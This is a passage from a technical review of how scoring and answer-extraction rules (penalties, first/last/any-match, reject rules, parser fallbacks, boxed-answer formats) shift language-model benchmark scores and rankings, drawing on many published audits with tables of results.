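| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.9 | 79.4 | 58.5 | 79.6 |

GPT-5 scored about what the arithmetic predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 5.6 points more than predicted and fell from 15th to 24th, so it must have abstained on questions it could answer, given more wrong answers, or both. Command R+ also fell further than predicted, and it had the highest abstention rate on all three benchmarks. Llama 3.1 405B gained more than ten points, which a penalty could not produce if the answers stayed the same. Its score rose almost as much when only the wording changed, so the penalty probably caused little of the gain.

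Penalties changed the overall ranking of the models little. On ARC, the rank correlation with ordinary scoring (1 means an identical order) was 0.94 for negative marking and 0.95 for a scheme in which models also state their confidence, compared with 0.93 for the reworded prompt. The confidence scheme gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one at low confidence, 2 or −2 at medium, and 3 or −6 at high. A model does best by claiming medium confidence when its chance of being right is above two-thirds, and high confidence when it is above 80%. Small changes in the answers can move a model several places on ARC because the scores are so close. Under ordinary scoring, the models ranked 8th and 16th were only 0.8 points apart.

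Schemes that allow several candidates had more effect on rankings. In elimination scoring, the model lists the options it believes are wrong, and the options it leaves are in effect its candidate answers. The score is the share of wrong options eliminated, or zero if the model eliminates the gold answer. If the model leaves the right answer and one wrong option out of four, it earns two thirds of a mark, the same as for ticking those two in Jennings and Bush's scheme. Under elimination scoring, the rank correlation with ordinary scoring fell to 0.80 on ARC.

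Part of that fall may come from responses the scorer couldn't read. Llama 3.1 70B scored 75.4 on MMLU under ordinary scoring and 14.2 under elimination, which *Check The Scoreboard* attributes to reluctance to rule options out. But the same model scored 0.2 when asked to spread probabilities over the options. A model that picks the right option three times in four should score far higher, unless the scorer couldn't use most of its responses.

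Another scheme lets the model try again after each wrong answer and takes off marks for every extra attempt. On SuperGPQA, it raised GPT-4.1's score from 39.4 to 80.5 and its rank from 17th to 4th. Some of this rise comes from the scheme itself, because random guessing with unlimited attempts would average half marks. All the results come from single runs, so they don't show how much each score would vary between runs.

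Two other experiments suggest that models respond poorly to announced penalties. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam that deducts marks for wrong answers. Without the marking scheme in the prompt, the model gained 489 marks and lost 181, for a total of 308. With the scheme in the prompt and permission to skip questions, which should have reduced its losses, it gained 404 and lost 206, for a total of 198.

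Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions and told models they could abstain. On questions that GPT-4.1-mini had consistently answered correctly before the change, it chose a wrong option 27.8%, 27.6% and 26.6% of the time under stated penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 points. The prompt's wording had a much larger effect than the size of the penalty. The rate was 41.1% when the prompt gave only the penalty, and 27.6% when it also told the model to abstain if no option was valid. A rule that removes the benefit of hedging therefore won't necessarily stop a model from hedging, even if the prompt states the rule.

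### What rescoring leaves uncertain

Rescoring stored responses avoids this complication because the answers are fixed, so the effect of a rule on those responses is an exact count. Model A's any-match score is 9.0 points above its reject score, and that difference is uncertain only as an estimate for other questions or new responses.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger pool and compares two models by their score difference on each question. The same method works for one model under two rules. The difference between any-match and reject is 1 for the *h* responses and 0 for all others, so the standard error of the mean difference over *N* questions is √(*h*(1 − *h*)/*N*). For model A this is 0.9 points, which gives a 95% interval of 7.2 to 10.8 points for the difference.

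The comparison between A and B is less certain. If their scores were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.2 points, and neither B's 4.0-point lead under reject nor A's 3.5-point lead under any-match would be statistically significant. But models tend to miss the same questions, which makes a question-by-question comparison more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of the gap is close to that of one model's own accuracy. In this example, that is about 1.6 points under reject and 1.5 under any-match. With those standard errors, B leads by 0.9 to 7.1 points under reject and A leads by 0.5 to 6.5 points under any-match, so both leads are significant.

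Adding questions would narrow both intervals without settling which model is better. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that error from choices such as the judge or the prompt does not shrink as the number of questions grows. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that took such choices into account. For choices like the scoring method, Messing recommends either averaging over the alternatives or reporting how much the result depends on them. Benchmark maintainers who have stored the responses can do this with little extra work by publishing *c*, *m* and *h* for each model.

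A stored response is also only one draw from the model, which might write "B or C" today and "B" tomorrow. Wang found that, in comparisons between models, this variation is typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions. Rescoring one response per question cannot separate these two sources of variation. Averaging the scores of several responses to each question reduces the noise. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, Miller calculates that two responses per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half.

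Related questions add uncertainty, because a passage that confuses a model can affect its answers to every question about that passage. On the reading test DROP, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for shared passages, compared with 0.44 points without allowing for them. Leaderboards compare many models at once, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the question-by-question method to more than two models.

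The values of *m* and *h* describe a model under particular test conditions. *Online test administration results in students selecting more responses to multiple-choice-multiple-response items* (2021) reports that students taking a physics reasoning test ticked more options when the test was online. On the four questions that had one right option but allowed several ticks, their scores fell substantially under all-or-nothing marking, which fails any answer with an extra tick. A model's share of multiple-candidate responses could likewise change with the prompt or the length limit, and stored responses show only how the model answered under the original conditions.

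## Experiments that change which candidate is counted

Rescoring stored responses shows exactly how a rule changes the score, but not which rule correctly identifies the answer the model settled on. Someone has to read the responses to determine that, so the most useful experiments check each rule against a human or a capable judge. Most of these experiments compare first-match, last-match and any-match rules. Experiments that score the same responses with and without a reject rule are hard to find, so readers have to infer the reject rule's effect from the other experiments.

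### Three rules checked against a judge

A 2026 audit applied three scoring rules to 500 responses from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. The prompt told the model to work step by step and put its final answer between answer tags. One rule was any-match, another used the last number in the response, and the third used only the text between the tags. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, also read each response and recorded the final answer, or none if the model never reached one.

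The judge rated 140 of the 500 responses correct. In the table, precision is the share of credited responses that were correct, and recall is the share of correct responses that the rule credited.

| Rule | Correct and credited | Wrong but credited | Correct but missed | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-match | 135 | 57 | 5 | 0.703 | 0.964 | 38.4% |
| Last number | 128 | 5 | 12 | 0.962 | 0.914 | 26.6% |
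| Answer tag only | 44 | 2 | 96 | 0.957 | 0.314 | 9.2% |
| Judge | 140 | – | – | – | – | 28.0% |

Any-match overstated accuracy by 10.4 points. In 57 responses, the gold number appeared in the working, but the model ended on a different number or never finished. The last-number rule came within 1.4 points of the judge, partly because some of its errors raised the score and others lowered it. It tends to miss a correct answer when the closing sentence restates the problem. For example, it extracts 7 from a response that ends by saying that Mike pays $3 every 7 days.

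The tag rule is a form of format-strict scoring. It was about as precise as the last-number rule, so its low score came mostly from responses that lacked the tags. In other runs with the same prompt, the untrained model used the tags in only about 40% of its responses.

A reject rule that counted every number in the text would fail almost all of these responses, because a worked solution to an arithmetic problem nearly always contains several numbers. A rule that counted only the numbers between the tags could remove credit from at most 46 responses, and the judge agreed with 44 of those.

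The audit covers one model and one random seed. The auditor checked the judge against hand labels on only 50 responses. The two agreed on 48, and the auditor attributed both mismatches to mistakes in the hand labels. Even if the judge was right on all 50, its error rate could be nearly 6%, or about 29 responses in 500. The last-number rule disagreed with the judge on only 17, so judge errors could explain its small shortfall. Any-match disagreed on 62 and the tag rule on 98, which is too many for judge errors to explain. The gap between any-match and last number doesn't depend on the judge, and it was almost the same in a separate evaluation of the untrained model (37.7% against 25.8%).

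The auditor also used each rule as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the model samples several responses to a problem and training favors the ones that score best. Each run used 100 problems. Each trained model then answered 50 test problems once, without random sampling, and the judge read the responses. The untrained model got 23 right, compared with 23 after training with the any-match reward, 24 with the tag reward, and 16 with the last-number reward.

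The rule that was the most accurate measure of the three therefore produced the worst model on this test. The evidence is thin, because a drop of seven problems in 50 is only about one and a half standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. The order also changed when the auditor sampled responses with some randomness and scored them by last number. Accuracy was 26.5% for the untrained model, 28.2% with the tag reward, 32.5% with the last-number reward and 34.3% with the any-match reward.

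A scoring rule can exaggerate what training achieved. In the run with the tag reward, accuracy by the tag rule rose from 10.0% to 27.0%, but use of the tags also rose, from 41.7% to 89.0%. Much of the apparent gain in mathematics probably came from the model using the tags more often.

### First and last mentions

The last-number rule works well when solutions end on their result, as mathematics solutions usually do, but answers to multiple-choice questions often end differently. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained several models to reason in Greek and compared them with the originals. They prompted the models to write a line reading "The answer is" followed by a letter, but their first scorer took the last option mentioned anywhere in the response. If a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the scorer recorded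 one of the rejected options as the answer.

The scorer did not originally read the requested line first, which penalized models that wrote long explanations and spared terse ones. On one set of questions, this gave the trained model a false advantage of 29.8 points, whereas changing only the random seed in training moved the score by up to 7.7 points. The advantage disappeared once Kirouane and Petrocheilos made the scorer read the requested line first, although they don't report the remaining difference.

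They used the answer line as their check instead of a human reader. This is reasonable when the line is present, since the prompt told the model to put its answer there. But one of their released models omitted the line from 24% of its responses to Greek questions, and for those the scorer still falls back on searching the text.

First-match rules fail in the opposite way, by counting a value the model mentions before it reaches its answer. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) studied whether a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model does better on competition mathematics after reading four earlier solutions. The prompt contained the problem alone, the problem with the four final answers, or the problem with the four full solutions. The original scorer took the first valid answer in each response, which might be a supplied answer the model quoted before giving its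 own.

Farmanfarmaian generated 1,416 new responses, scored each once by its first answer and once by its final answer, and read every response for which the two rules gave different results. The final-answer rule takes the last boxed answer, or uses other cues if there is no box. The table covers the cases where all four supplied solutions were wrong.

| What the model saw | The two rules extract different answers | The verdict changes |
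|---|---|---|
| Four solutions | 13.2% | 4.5% |
| Their final answers only | 37.7% | 10.5% |
| The problem only | 37.7% | 7.7% |

The rules often picked different answers without changing the verdict, because both answers were wrong. Counting responses with several candidates can therefore greatly overstate how much a scoring rule affects accuracy. The original worry was also misplaced, since responses written after reading the solutions changed least.

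The choice of scoring rule still overturned one finding. When at least two of the supplied solutions were right, showing the model full solutions instead of bare answers seemed to raise accuracy by 16.1 points under first-match scoring, but the gain was 0.8 points under final-answer scoring. Farmanfarmaian traced the difference to 24 responses in the answers-only condition that mentioned an intermediate value before ending on the correct boxed answer.

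The main comparisons had the same direction under both scoring rules. When the model saw four wrong solutions, it scored lower than when it saw only the problem, by 11.8 points under first-match scoring and 15.9 under final-answer scoring. It scored higher when it saw at least two correct solutions, by 29.0 and 24.2 points respectively.

Other comparisons show gaps of similar size. First-match and last-match scores differed by 9.5 points on MMAD, a benchmark of industrial inspection images. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a Llama model's score rose from 14.0 to 27.5 when the scorer read the whole answer instead of only its first listed segment.

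Such gaps are hard to interpret unless someone reads the responses. In the rescoring experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, the last-number rule credited 33 more responses than a rule that took the number after a set marker, because some responses continued past the marker or gave a later final value. A third rule, which scored lowest, looked for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign, and these also matched intermediate arithmetic. The book presents this as proof that the choice of rule matters, without claiming that any of the three is correct. It recommends testing a scorer on hand-labelled responses, including some with several boxed answers.

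### Repeated and rejected answers

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) examined how chat models change short factual answers when a user replies. Its main scorer, a form of any-match, accepted a response if it contained the gold answer as whole words, or if the gold answer contained the response.

After answering, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the header that opens a new assistant turn and then repeated its answer. The first answer was joined directly to the header, so the scorer often failed to recognize that answer. Cutting the text at the first header changed between 9% and 19% of the model's labels for the second turn.

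The effect is large, but it is weak evidence about responses with several candidates, because a repeated answer is still one candidate and the scorer missed it. The faulty labels still produced an apparent finding. Of 61 questions that Llama seemed to have answered wrongly twice, up to nine were answered correctly on a later turn, even though the user had not supplied the answer. After Tran cut the text, 54 of the 61 still counted as wrong twice, and only two of those were later answered correctly, both in a fresh chat.

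Mistral-7B's replies are better evidence about several candidates, because they often named the gold answer while rejecting it. Tran's example is "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", which any-match credits when the gold answer is Edward Hopper. In one experiment, the user supplied the correct answer to each of 139 questions that Mistral had already got wrong twice. When the user stated the answer directly, any-match counted 72% of the replies as correct, while a language model that read them in full counted 55%. When the user presented the answer as a retrieved note, the figures were 71% and 25%.

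This set-up makes the error more likely because the user has just shown the model the gold answer. Multiple-choice prompts do much the same by listing the gold answer among the options.

Careful reading isn't perfectly reliable either. Two people independently labelled 300 of the responses. In 272 cases, both gave a clear verdict on whether the model endorsed the gold answer, and they agreed on 253 of these (93%). Tran's model judge fell short of the accuracy standard set before the experiment, so any-match remained the main scorer and the other readings are reported beside it.

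### Reasoning models

Jo and colleagues tried five extraction rules on five reasoning models. One rule also changed the prompt to ask for a particular format, and the other four differed only in what they searched for. Since all of them take the last match, the scores differ because the rules treat different pieces of text as candidates, or find none.

On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the ranking of three models from the same family changed with the extraction rule. The last row shows Answer Regeneration, a method Jo and colleagues propose to replace extraction rules.

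| Rule | Order of the Qwen3 models, best first |
|---|---|
| A narrow set of phrases, such as "The answer is" | 8B, 32B, 14B |
| A wider set, including "X is the correct answer" | 14B, 32B, 8B |
| Last option letter in parentheses | 8B, 14B, 32B |
| Answer Regeneration | 32B, 14B, 8B |

The gap between two models can also change depending on which candidate is counted. On the harder MMLU-Pro, R1-Qwen3-8B scored 53.5 and R1-Llama-8B scored 37.6 with the wider set of phrases. Taking the last single capital letter instead cut that lead from 15.9 points to 3.1.

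On GSM8K, the standard flexible-extract filter gave Qwen3-32B 33.3% and R1-Qwen3-8B 85.1%. Matching answer phrases instead raised Qwen3-32B to 89.6% and lowered R1-Qwen3-8B to 83.4%. A loose rule that suits one model can therefore fail badly on another, so the last-number rule, which did well in the Qwen2.5-0.5B audit, may not do as well on models that write differently. The scores alone don't show how often flexible-extract took the wrong number and how often it found none.

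With a limit of 4,096 tokens, between 2.8% and 6.8% of each model's responses ended while the model was still reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, the last-capital-letter rule still found an answer in about 96% of these and was right on 42.1%, which added about 2.6 points to the model's accuracy. Some of the credited letters may have been real conclusions, but others were probably options the model was still considering. The phrase-based rule found answers less often, returning none for 31% to 55% of the unfinished responses from three other models.

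Answer Regeneration gives the model the question and its reasoning again, adds the word "Answer:", and takes the option the model then rates most probable, so the scorer doesn't have to search the reasoning. On MMLU it beat the best extraction rule for every model, by 1.2 to 5.0 points. Jo and colleagues count the new ranking of the Qwen3 models in its favor, since larger models usually do better. This is weak evidence, because a scorer could produce the expected ranking without identifying the models' answers accurately.

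Their hand check is stronger. They labelled 300 responses on which regeneration and the extraction rules disagreed, and regeneration matched the labels far more often. However, the reported results leave out responses that gave no definite answer or several option letters, which are the cases where a reject rule would matter most. Regeneration also always returns one option, even for "B or C", so it may credit a choice that the original response never made.

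### Human readers who reject conflicting answers

All the rules so far either pick one candidate or accept any of them, so they are only indirectly relevant to a reject rule. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) is more directly relevant because its human annotators could decline to extract an answer. Five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters answered 50 multiple-choice questions under four prompts, which produced 1,000 responses. Without seeing the gold answers or model names, four annotators recorded the option chosen in each response or marked the response as having no valid answer.

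Conflicting answers were the most common reason for marking a response invalid. The other reasons were refusals, irrelevant responses, letters that didn't match the option text, and responses cut off at 512 tokens.

| Prompt | Responses | Conflicting answers | Invalid for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 250 | 5 | 11 |
| Reasoning, then a fixed answer line | 250 | 11 | 18 |
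| Fixed answer line only | 250 | 3 | 2 |
| Five worked examples | 250 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 23 | 35 |

These counts limit how much a reject rule of this kind could lower accuracy. If all 23 conflicting responses included the gold answer, failing them all instead of crediting them all would lower average accuracy by 2.3 points. With reasoning, the limit is 4.4 points. A single model could lose more, up to 11.5 points if it had written all 23, because each model contributed only 200 responses.

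The annotators' "conflicting" category doesn't match a rule that counts option letters. For example, one response to a question about light waves, where option C is "Both of these", describes both effects correctly but then answers A. The annotators marked it as conflicting because its reasoning contradicts its answer, even though it chooses only one option. Their instructions also let them accept a response whose reasoning led coherently to one answer, even if it never named that answer outright. They were rejecting incoherent conclusions, not every response that mentions a second option.

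Automatic extraction agreed less with the annotators when the models reasoned first. Molfese and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance and is scaled here to a maximum of 100. A set of 18 text patterns scored 97.9 when the prompt asked only for a fixed answer line, but 84.3 when it also asked for reasoning. The score for xFinder, a pair of language models trained to extract answers, fell from 98.4 to about 90. Agreement between the annotators fell only from 98.7 to 97.0.

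The choice of extractor affected the weakest models most. On the full benchmark of 5,700 questions with reasoning, switching from text patterns to xFinder's extraction raised Llama-2-7B from 37.7% to 43.7% and Llama-3.2-1B from 38.8% to 44.9%. The other three models gained at most 1.0 point. Part of this gain comes from responses in which the patterns found no answer, so choosing a different candidate doesn't explain all of it.

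When xFinder disagreed with the annotators, it had usually extracted an answer from a response they had marked invalid. To test this on a larger scale, Molfese and colleagues had a language model argue for two different options on the same question and joined the conflicting arguments into one response. xFinder was trained to report when a response has no valid answer, but the larger version did so for only 3.3% of these responses and the smaller version for 0.6%.

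xFinder sometimes even answered the question itself. In another test, the supposed response listed every option and added that the right one was easy to identify, without naming it. The larger version still extracted an answer from 58.9% of these texts, and 68.2% of the answers it extracted were correct. A text that chose nothing would therefore have earned credit about 40% of the time on a four-option test.

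Molfese and colleagues measured how often people reject conflicting answers and found that an extraction model rarely does, but they did not compare accuracy with and without the rule. *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) applies such a rule to mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Its scorer takes the answer from the last box in a response and rejects "ambiguous multiple answers". By that description, "3 or 5" in the last box would fail, but a response with 3 in one box and 5 in a later one would be scored on the 5. The description gives no count of responses that failed this check. To measure the rule's effect directly, researchers would have to score the same responses without the check and read the ones whose verdict changed.

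## Experiments that separate unreadable format from several answers

A strict score can differ from a lenient one because some responses contain several candidate answers, because some give a single answer in a format the strict scorer can't read, or for both reasons. The two totals don't show which. Researchers can find out by rescoring stored responses, changing one part of the scorer at a time, and reading the responses whose scores change.

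### Fallbacks in eight image benchmarks

Hasan and Lwowski applied this method to eight published benchmarks of questions about images. They scored responses from five small open vision-language models with each benchmark's own code. They then changed only the fallback, marking a response wrong whenever the parser found no answer in it. The table shows how much accuracy the original fallback added over this version.

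| Benchmark | Fallback when the parser finds no answer | Responses that reached it (range over models) | Most it added for any model, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAD | Option whose text looks most like the response | 0–37% | 22.0 |
| OmniMedVQA | Same | 1–39% | 8.3 |
| PMC-VQA | Same | 0–61% | 9.7 |
| MMMU | Random option | 4–27% | 8.7 |
| ScienceQA | Random option | 7–84% | 30.3 |
| POPE | Always "yes" | 0–5% | 2.5 |
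| MathVista | A language model extracts the answer, then the most similar option | 1–4% | 1.7 |
| MathVision | None; the response is wrong | 54–69% | 0 |

A fallback that runs often doesn't necessarily inflate scores. More than half of the responses on MathVision had no readable answer, but they received no credit. MMAD's fallback always picks an option, even if the response barely resembles it. When a model was asked whether an industrial part was defective and replied "The object is a nail", the scorer turned this into "Yes" and marked it right. MathVista uses the same kind of text matching, but only after a language model has extracted the answer. The matching added an average of 0.9 points, but would have added about 10 without the extraction step.

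ScienceQA gives the clearest example of a pure format problem, one that can arise without any response giving two answers. Its parser accepts only "The answer is B.", but the models mostly wrote "The answer is (B)." The parser failed on 507 of Llama-3.2-11B's responses, and 460 of those used the version with parentheses. The official scorer picked a random option for each failure, which gave the model a score of 44.8%. Accepting both versions, with no guessing, gave 74.3% on the same responses. Keeping the original parser and marking the failures wrong would have given about 14.5%.

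### The swings on MMAD

The MMAD prompt asks for only an option letter. Three of the five models always complied, and their scores were the same whether responses without a letter were marked wrong or handled by the official scorer's fallback. Pixtral-12B gave no letter in 489 of 1,670 responses (29%), and Llama-3.2-11B gave none in 37%. Pixtral scored 44.4% when those responses were marked wrong and 65.6% under the official scorer, while Llama scored 52.2% and 74.1%.

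Responses with several answers can't explain these swings of 21 and 22 points. Of 8,350 responses, 19 had two option letters, and none of these reached the fallback because the parser took a letter from each. Pixtral wrote all 19, and a rule rejecting them could have lowered its score by at most 1.1 points. Running out of space doesn't fully explain the swings either. When Hasan and Lwowski raised the limit from 16 to 64 tokens, 27% of Pixtral's responses and 33% of Llama's still had no letter, and the swings were still 18.3 and 17.1 points.

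Counting letters would miss a response that names both options in words, so Hasan and Lwowski had people label 130 responses from the two models, 110 without a readable letter and 20 with one. The labellers saw the question, the options and the response, but not the gold answer or any scorer's verdict. They recorded the option the model had committed to, by letter or in words, or chose NONE if it never committed and MULTIPLE if it gave contradictory answers. Two people labelled 40 of the responses separately and agreed on 38. Claude Opus 4.8, used as a judge, matched the human label on 127 of the 130.

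Of the 110 responses without a readable letter, only 23% committed to an option, yet the official scorer marked 72% of the 110 correct. Marking them all wrong was also inaccurate, because 17% gave the gold answer in words, such as "No." If the sample is typical, crediting those answers would add five or six points to the two models' average score, far less than the fallback added.

The analysis of scoring errors treats NONE and MULTIPLE alike because neither deserves credit, so it doesn't show how many of the unreadable responses gave contradictory answers. Anyone could count those from the public labels. The count wouldn't affect the swings, since the scorer with no fallback already failed all the unreadable responses for lacking a letter.

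A lenient scorer can also give a model a lower score than a strict scorer would. On PMC-VQA, a set of medical questions, the official code compares the response with the option texts even when its parser has already found a letter. For Llama, this replaced a correct letter with a different option on 153 of 600 questions. The official score was 19 points lower than the score from the letters alone.

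Scoring by probability avoids parsing, but it has its own bias. Hasan and Lwowski tested this method on OmniMedVQA by taking the option letter that Llama rated most probable. This selected A for 459 of 600 questions, although A was correct only 29% of the time. Llama scored 40.3% with this method and 56.5% with the official fallback.

### A readable model whose score still changed

On MMAD, the parser found a letter in every response from the reasoning model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, so the fallback never ran. But the model scored 68.9% when the parser kept the first match and 78.4% when it kept the last. The first match was often a letter from the list of options, which the model repeats in its reasoning.

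Of the thirteen scoring scripts in MMAD's public code, eleven keep the last letter in a response and two keep the first. The last letter matched the model's stated answer in all 1,666 responses where Hasan and Lwowski could compare them, while the first letter differed in 15.9%. Each question has two options, so each mismatch changes the verdict. The net loss of 9.5 points implies that the first-match rule marked about 210 right answers wrong and about 50 wrong answers right.

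The choice between first-match and last-match scoring also affects comparisons. A version of the model without the reasoning step scored 83.7%, which is 5.3 points higher than the version with it under last-match scoring and 14.8 points higher under first-match scoring.

A reject rule would fail nearly all of these responses unless it checked only the text after the reasoning. MMMU-Pro, the successor to MMMU, has a similar restriction. Its parser searches only the text after the last "Answer:", whereas MMMU's parser searched the entire response.

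Hasan and Lwowski recommend that benchmarks report how often the fallback runs, where the parser looks and which match it keeps. They also suggest publishing accuracy under at least two rules, one that fails unreadable responses and one that picks the most similar option. Where the difference matters, people should read a sample of responses and use it to check a judge, which takes about one person-day per benchmark. The reported rates and accuracies would reveal a format problem, but they could miss responses that give several answers. A response of "A or B" has a readable letter, so it doesn't add to the fallback rate, and both suggested rules could give it the same mark. Benchmarks would also need to report the share of responses with several candidate answers.

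The main comparison is limited to five small models run in a compressed 4-bit form, although a control at 8 bits didn't make them follow the format. The human labels are most reliable for yes-or-no questions, where a model's answer is easiest to identify. Outside MMAD and ScienceQA, the fallback usually changed scores by only 1 to 5 points. Changing the fallback alone didn't robustly change the models' ranking, but accepting parentheses on ScienceQA moved Llama from last to fourth.

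### Accepting other formats while refusing hedged answers

A scorer can be lenient about format and still reject responses that give several answers. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, used such a scorer to study how much models gain from writing out their reasoning before they answer. Their main panel had 29 open models of up to 35 billion parameters, and every prompt asked for the final answer in a box.

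Their "strict scoring" credits only a correctly boxed answer. On GSM8K, the box must also be on the last line of text and contain a single answer, so strict scoring there combines format-strict scoring with a reject rule. "Content scoring" also accepts a right answer in the wrong form, such as an option's text instead of its letter. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks, content scoring gives no credit for hedged answers and marks a box wrong if it contains one option's letter and another option's text.

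Content scoring raised one model's accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard by as much as 77.1 points. This method still gave no credit for hedged answers, so the rise can't be due to crediting lists of alternatives. The table gives the median accuracy of the models in the panel.

| Benchmark and request | Strict scoring | Content scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, reasoning first | 91.9% | 92.1% |
| MATH-500, reasoning first | 77.2% | 77.2% |
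| BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning first | 51.9% | 78.6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, answer only | 30.5% | 58.8% |
| HotpotQA, answer only | 50.2% | 53.9% |

The gap depends on the benchmark as much as on the models. Nearly the same group of models had almost no gap on mathematics but a gap of more than 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard.

The gap between strict and content scoring doesn't always shrink in larger models. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B usually left out the box when asked for the answer alone. On GSM8K, 31,129 of its 38,251 replies were bare answers, typically three tokens long, which leaves little room for a second candidate. It scored 11.4% under strict scoring and 40.2% under content scoring.

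A prompt can also seem to improve a model's answers when it mostly improves their format. On BIG-Bench Hard, showing the models five solved examples raised average accuracy by 21.72 points under strict scoring but only 1.42 points under content scoring. The models mostly learned from the examples to use the box, and format compliance rose from 56.0% to 99.0%.

Three of the authors checked the content scorer by hand without seeing its verdicts. They read 215 GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard responses that strict scoring had marked wrong and content scoring had marked correct, and judged 98.1% of them correct. The raters differed in strictness: among responses that both scorers had marked wrong, one rater accepted 12 of 27, while the other two accepted 1 of 23 and 0 of 26. Including the lenient rater's verdicts changes the 98.1% to 95.3%, so the conclusion hardly depends on that rater.

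Ariel and colleagues also come close to testing a reject rule. On BIG-Bench Hard, 1,305 boxes contained the letter of one option and the text of another. For comparison, just one of the larger models gave 47,250 answers on that benchmark when asked for only the answer. Scoring these boxes by letter or by text, instead of failing them, changed any count of model pairs whose order reversed by at most one. This suggests that the scoring rule has little effect on model comparisons for this kind of conflict, but the test didn't cover responses such as "B or C" and didn't examine accuracy.

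### Format gains from training

Training can change where a model writes its answer, which makes format a problem when comparing scores from before and after training. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, studied models trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly mathematics. Developers often test such models on other subjects and take a higher score as evidence that the skill has transferred.

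Lyu generated responses from models before and after this training and scored them twice, once with answer extractors copied from public code, which mostly look for a box first, and once with a single extractor that also finds answers stated in the text. For one question about average speed, the original Qwen2.5-7B wrote "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." and the trained model put the letter B in a box. An extractor that reads only boxes marks only the trained model's response correct.

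On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, that trained model gained 30.6 points with the box-only extractor and 9.8 with Lyu's. Across four pairs of models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with Lyu's, so about 82% of the reported gain was due to format (95% interval, 77% to 87%). Among responses in which Lyu's extractor found an answer, the share containing a box rose from 26.6% before training to 58.3% after. The audit of GSM8K extractors included a training run with a similar effect, in which use of the answer tags rose along with the score.

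Lyu's extractor searches a response for six kinds of statement in a fixed order, starting with a boxed letter, and takes the last example of the first kind it finds. It does not reject responses that give several answers. If a response contains "The answer is B" and later "The answer is C", with no boxed letter, the extractor returns C without recording B.

A second check included a form of reject rule. Two language models extracted answers from 2,720 of the responses, and a third resolved their disagreements. The models were instructed to take the last answer if a response switched answers, ignore any further questions generated in the response, and report NONE if it gave more than one option as its final answer. Based on the extracted answers, format accounted for 77% of the gain.

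This check also puts an upper limit on how common unresolved alternatives were. Where Lyu's extractor found a letter, the readers reported the same letter in 98.6% of responses, so the extractor turned unresolved alternatives into a single answer in at most 1.4% of these. Most of the disagreement was over responses where the extractor had found no letter. The readers found an answer in many of them, and those answers were correct more often for the trained models (52.2%) than for the original ones (39.1%).

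The 9.8-point gain on ARC-Challenge is itself too high. Lyu's extractor found no answer in 56 of the original model's responses, compared with 7 of the trained model's. Another public extractor, which also takes letters from the text, found the right answer in 43 of those 56 and measured a gain of only 1.0 point. A second scorer can reveal a format problem in this way even if its own scores are wrong. On a sample of 80 questions, the readers found both models 90.0% accurate.

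The 82% figure doesn't apply to all training of this kind. In a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different method, format accounted for about 2% of the gain, because the original model already boxed nearly every answer when asked. The share also depends on the prompt. For one pair on MMLU, it was 88% and 86% under Lyu's two main prompts, but 31% under a prompt from a pilot study. Lyu chose the prompts and which extractor to use with each benchmark, so the results don't show how much of any developer's published gain is due to format. The four main pairs come from one family of releases.

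### A citation marker that made right answers wrong

Unwanted characters around an answer can have the same effect as a missing box. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) tested whether models correct an earlier mistake when they see evidence against it. In a side experiment with a small model, 154 of 400 responses were correct when the conversation contained no earlier answer, and 0 of 400 when it contained a wrong one. The wrong answer appeared to lower accuracy by 38.5 percentage points.

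Every response that the scorer failed gave the right answer followed by a source marker in square brackets. The prompt had asked for the marker, but the parser kept it as part of the answer, so the text didn't match the gold answer. When Pagadala and colleagues deleted the marker and reran the same parser, all 800 responses passed. The scoring error looked like a real effect because the model added the marker more often when it had seen the wrong answer.

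In two smaller cases from the same study, answer format accounted for only some of the failures. Of 12 responses from the model Nemotron that were marked wrong, six gave the right number but added a unit or description, such as "115 students", when the answer key had only the number. Crediting them would have raised the total from 24 to 30 out of 36. In another experiment, 118 of Nemotron's 203 completed search sessions had no readable answer. The scorer had rejected 23 answer lines because they were in bold type, but 92 responses were empty, so fixing the parser would not have recovered an answer from them.

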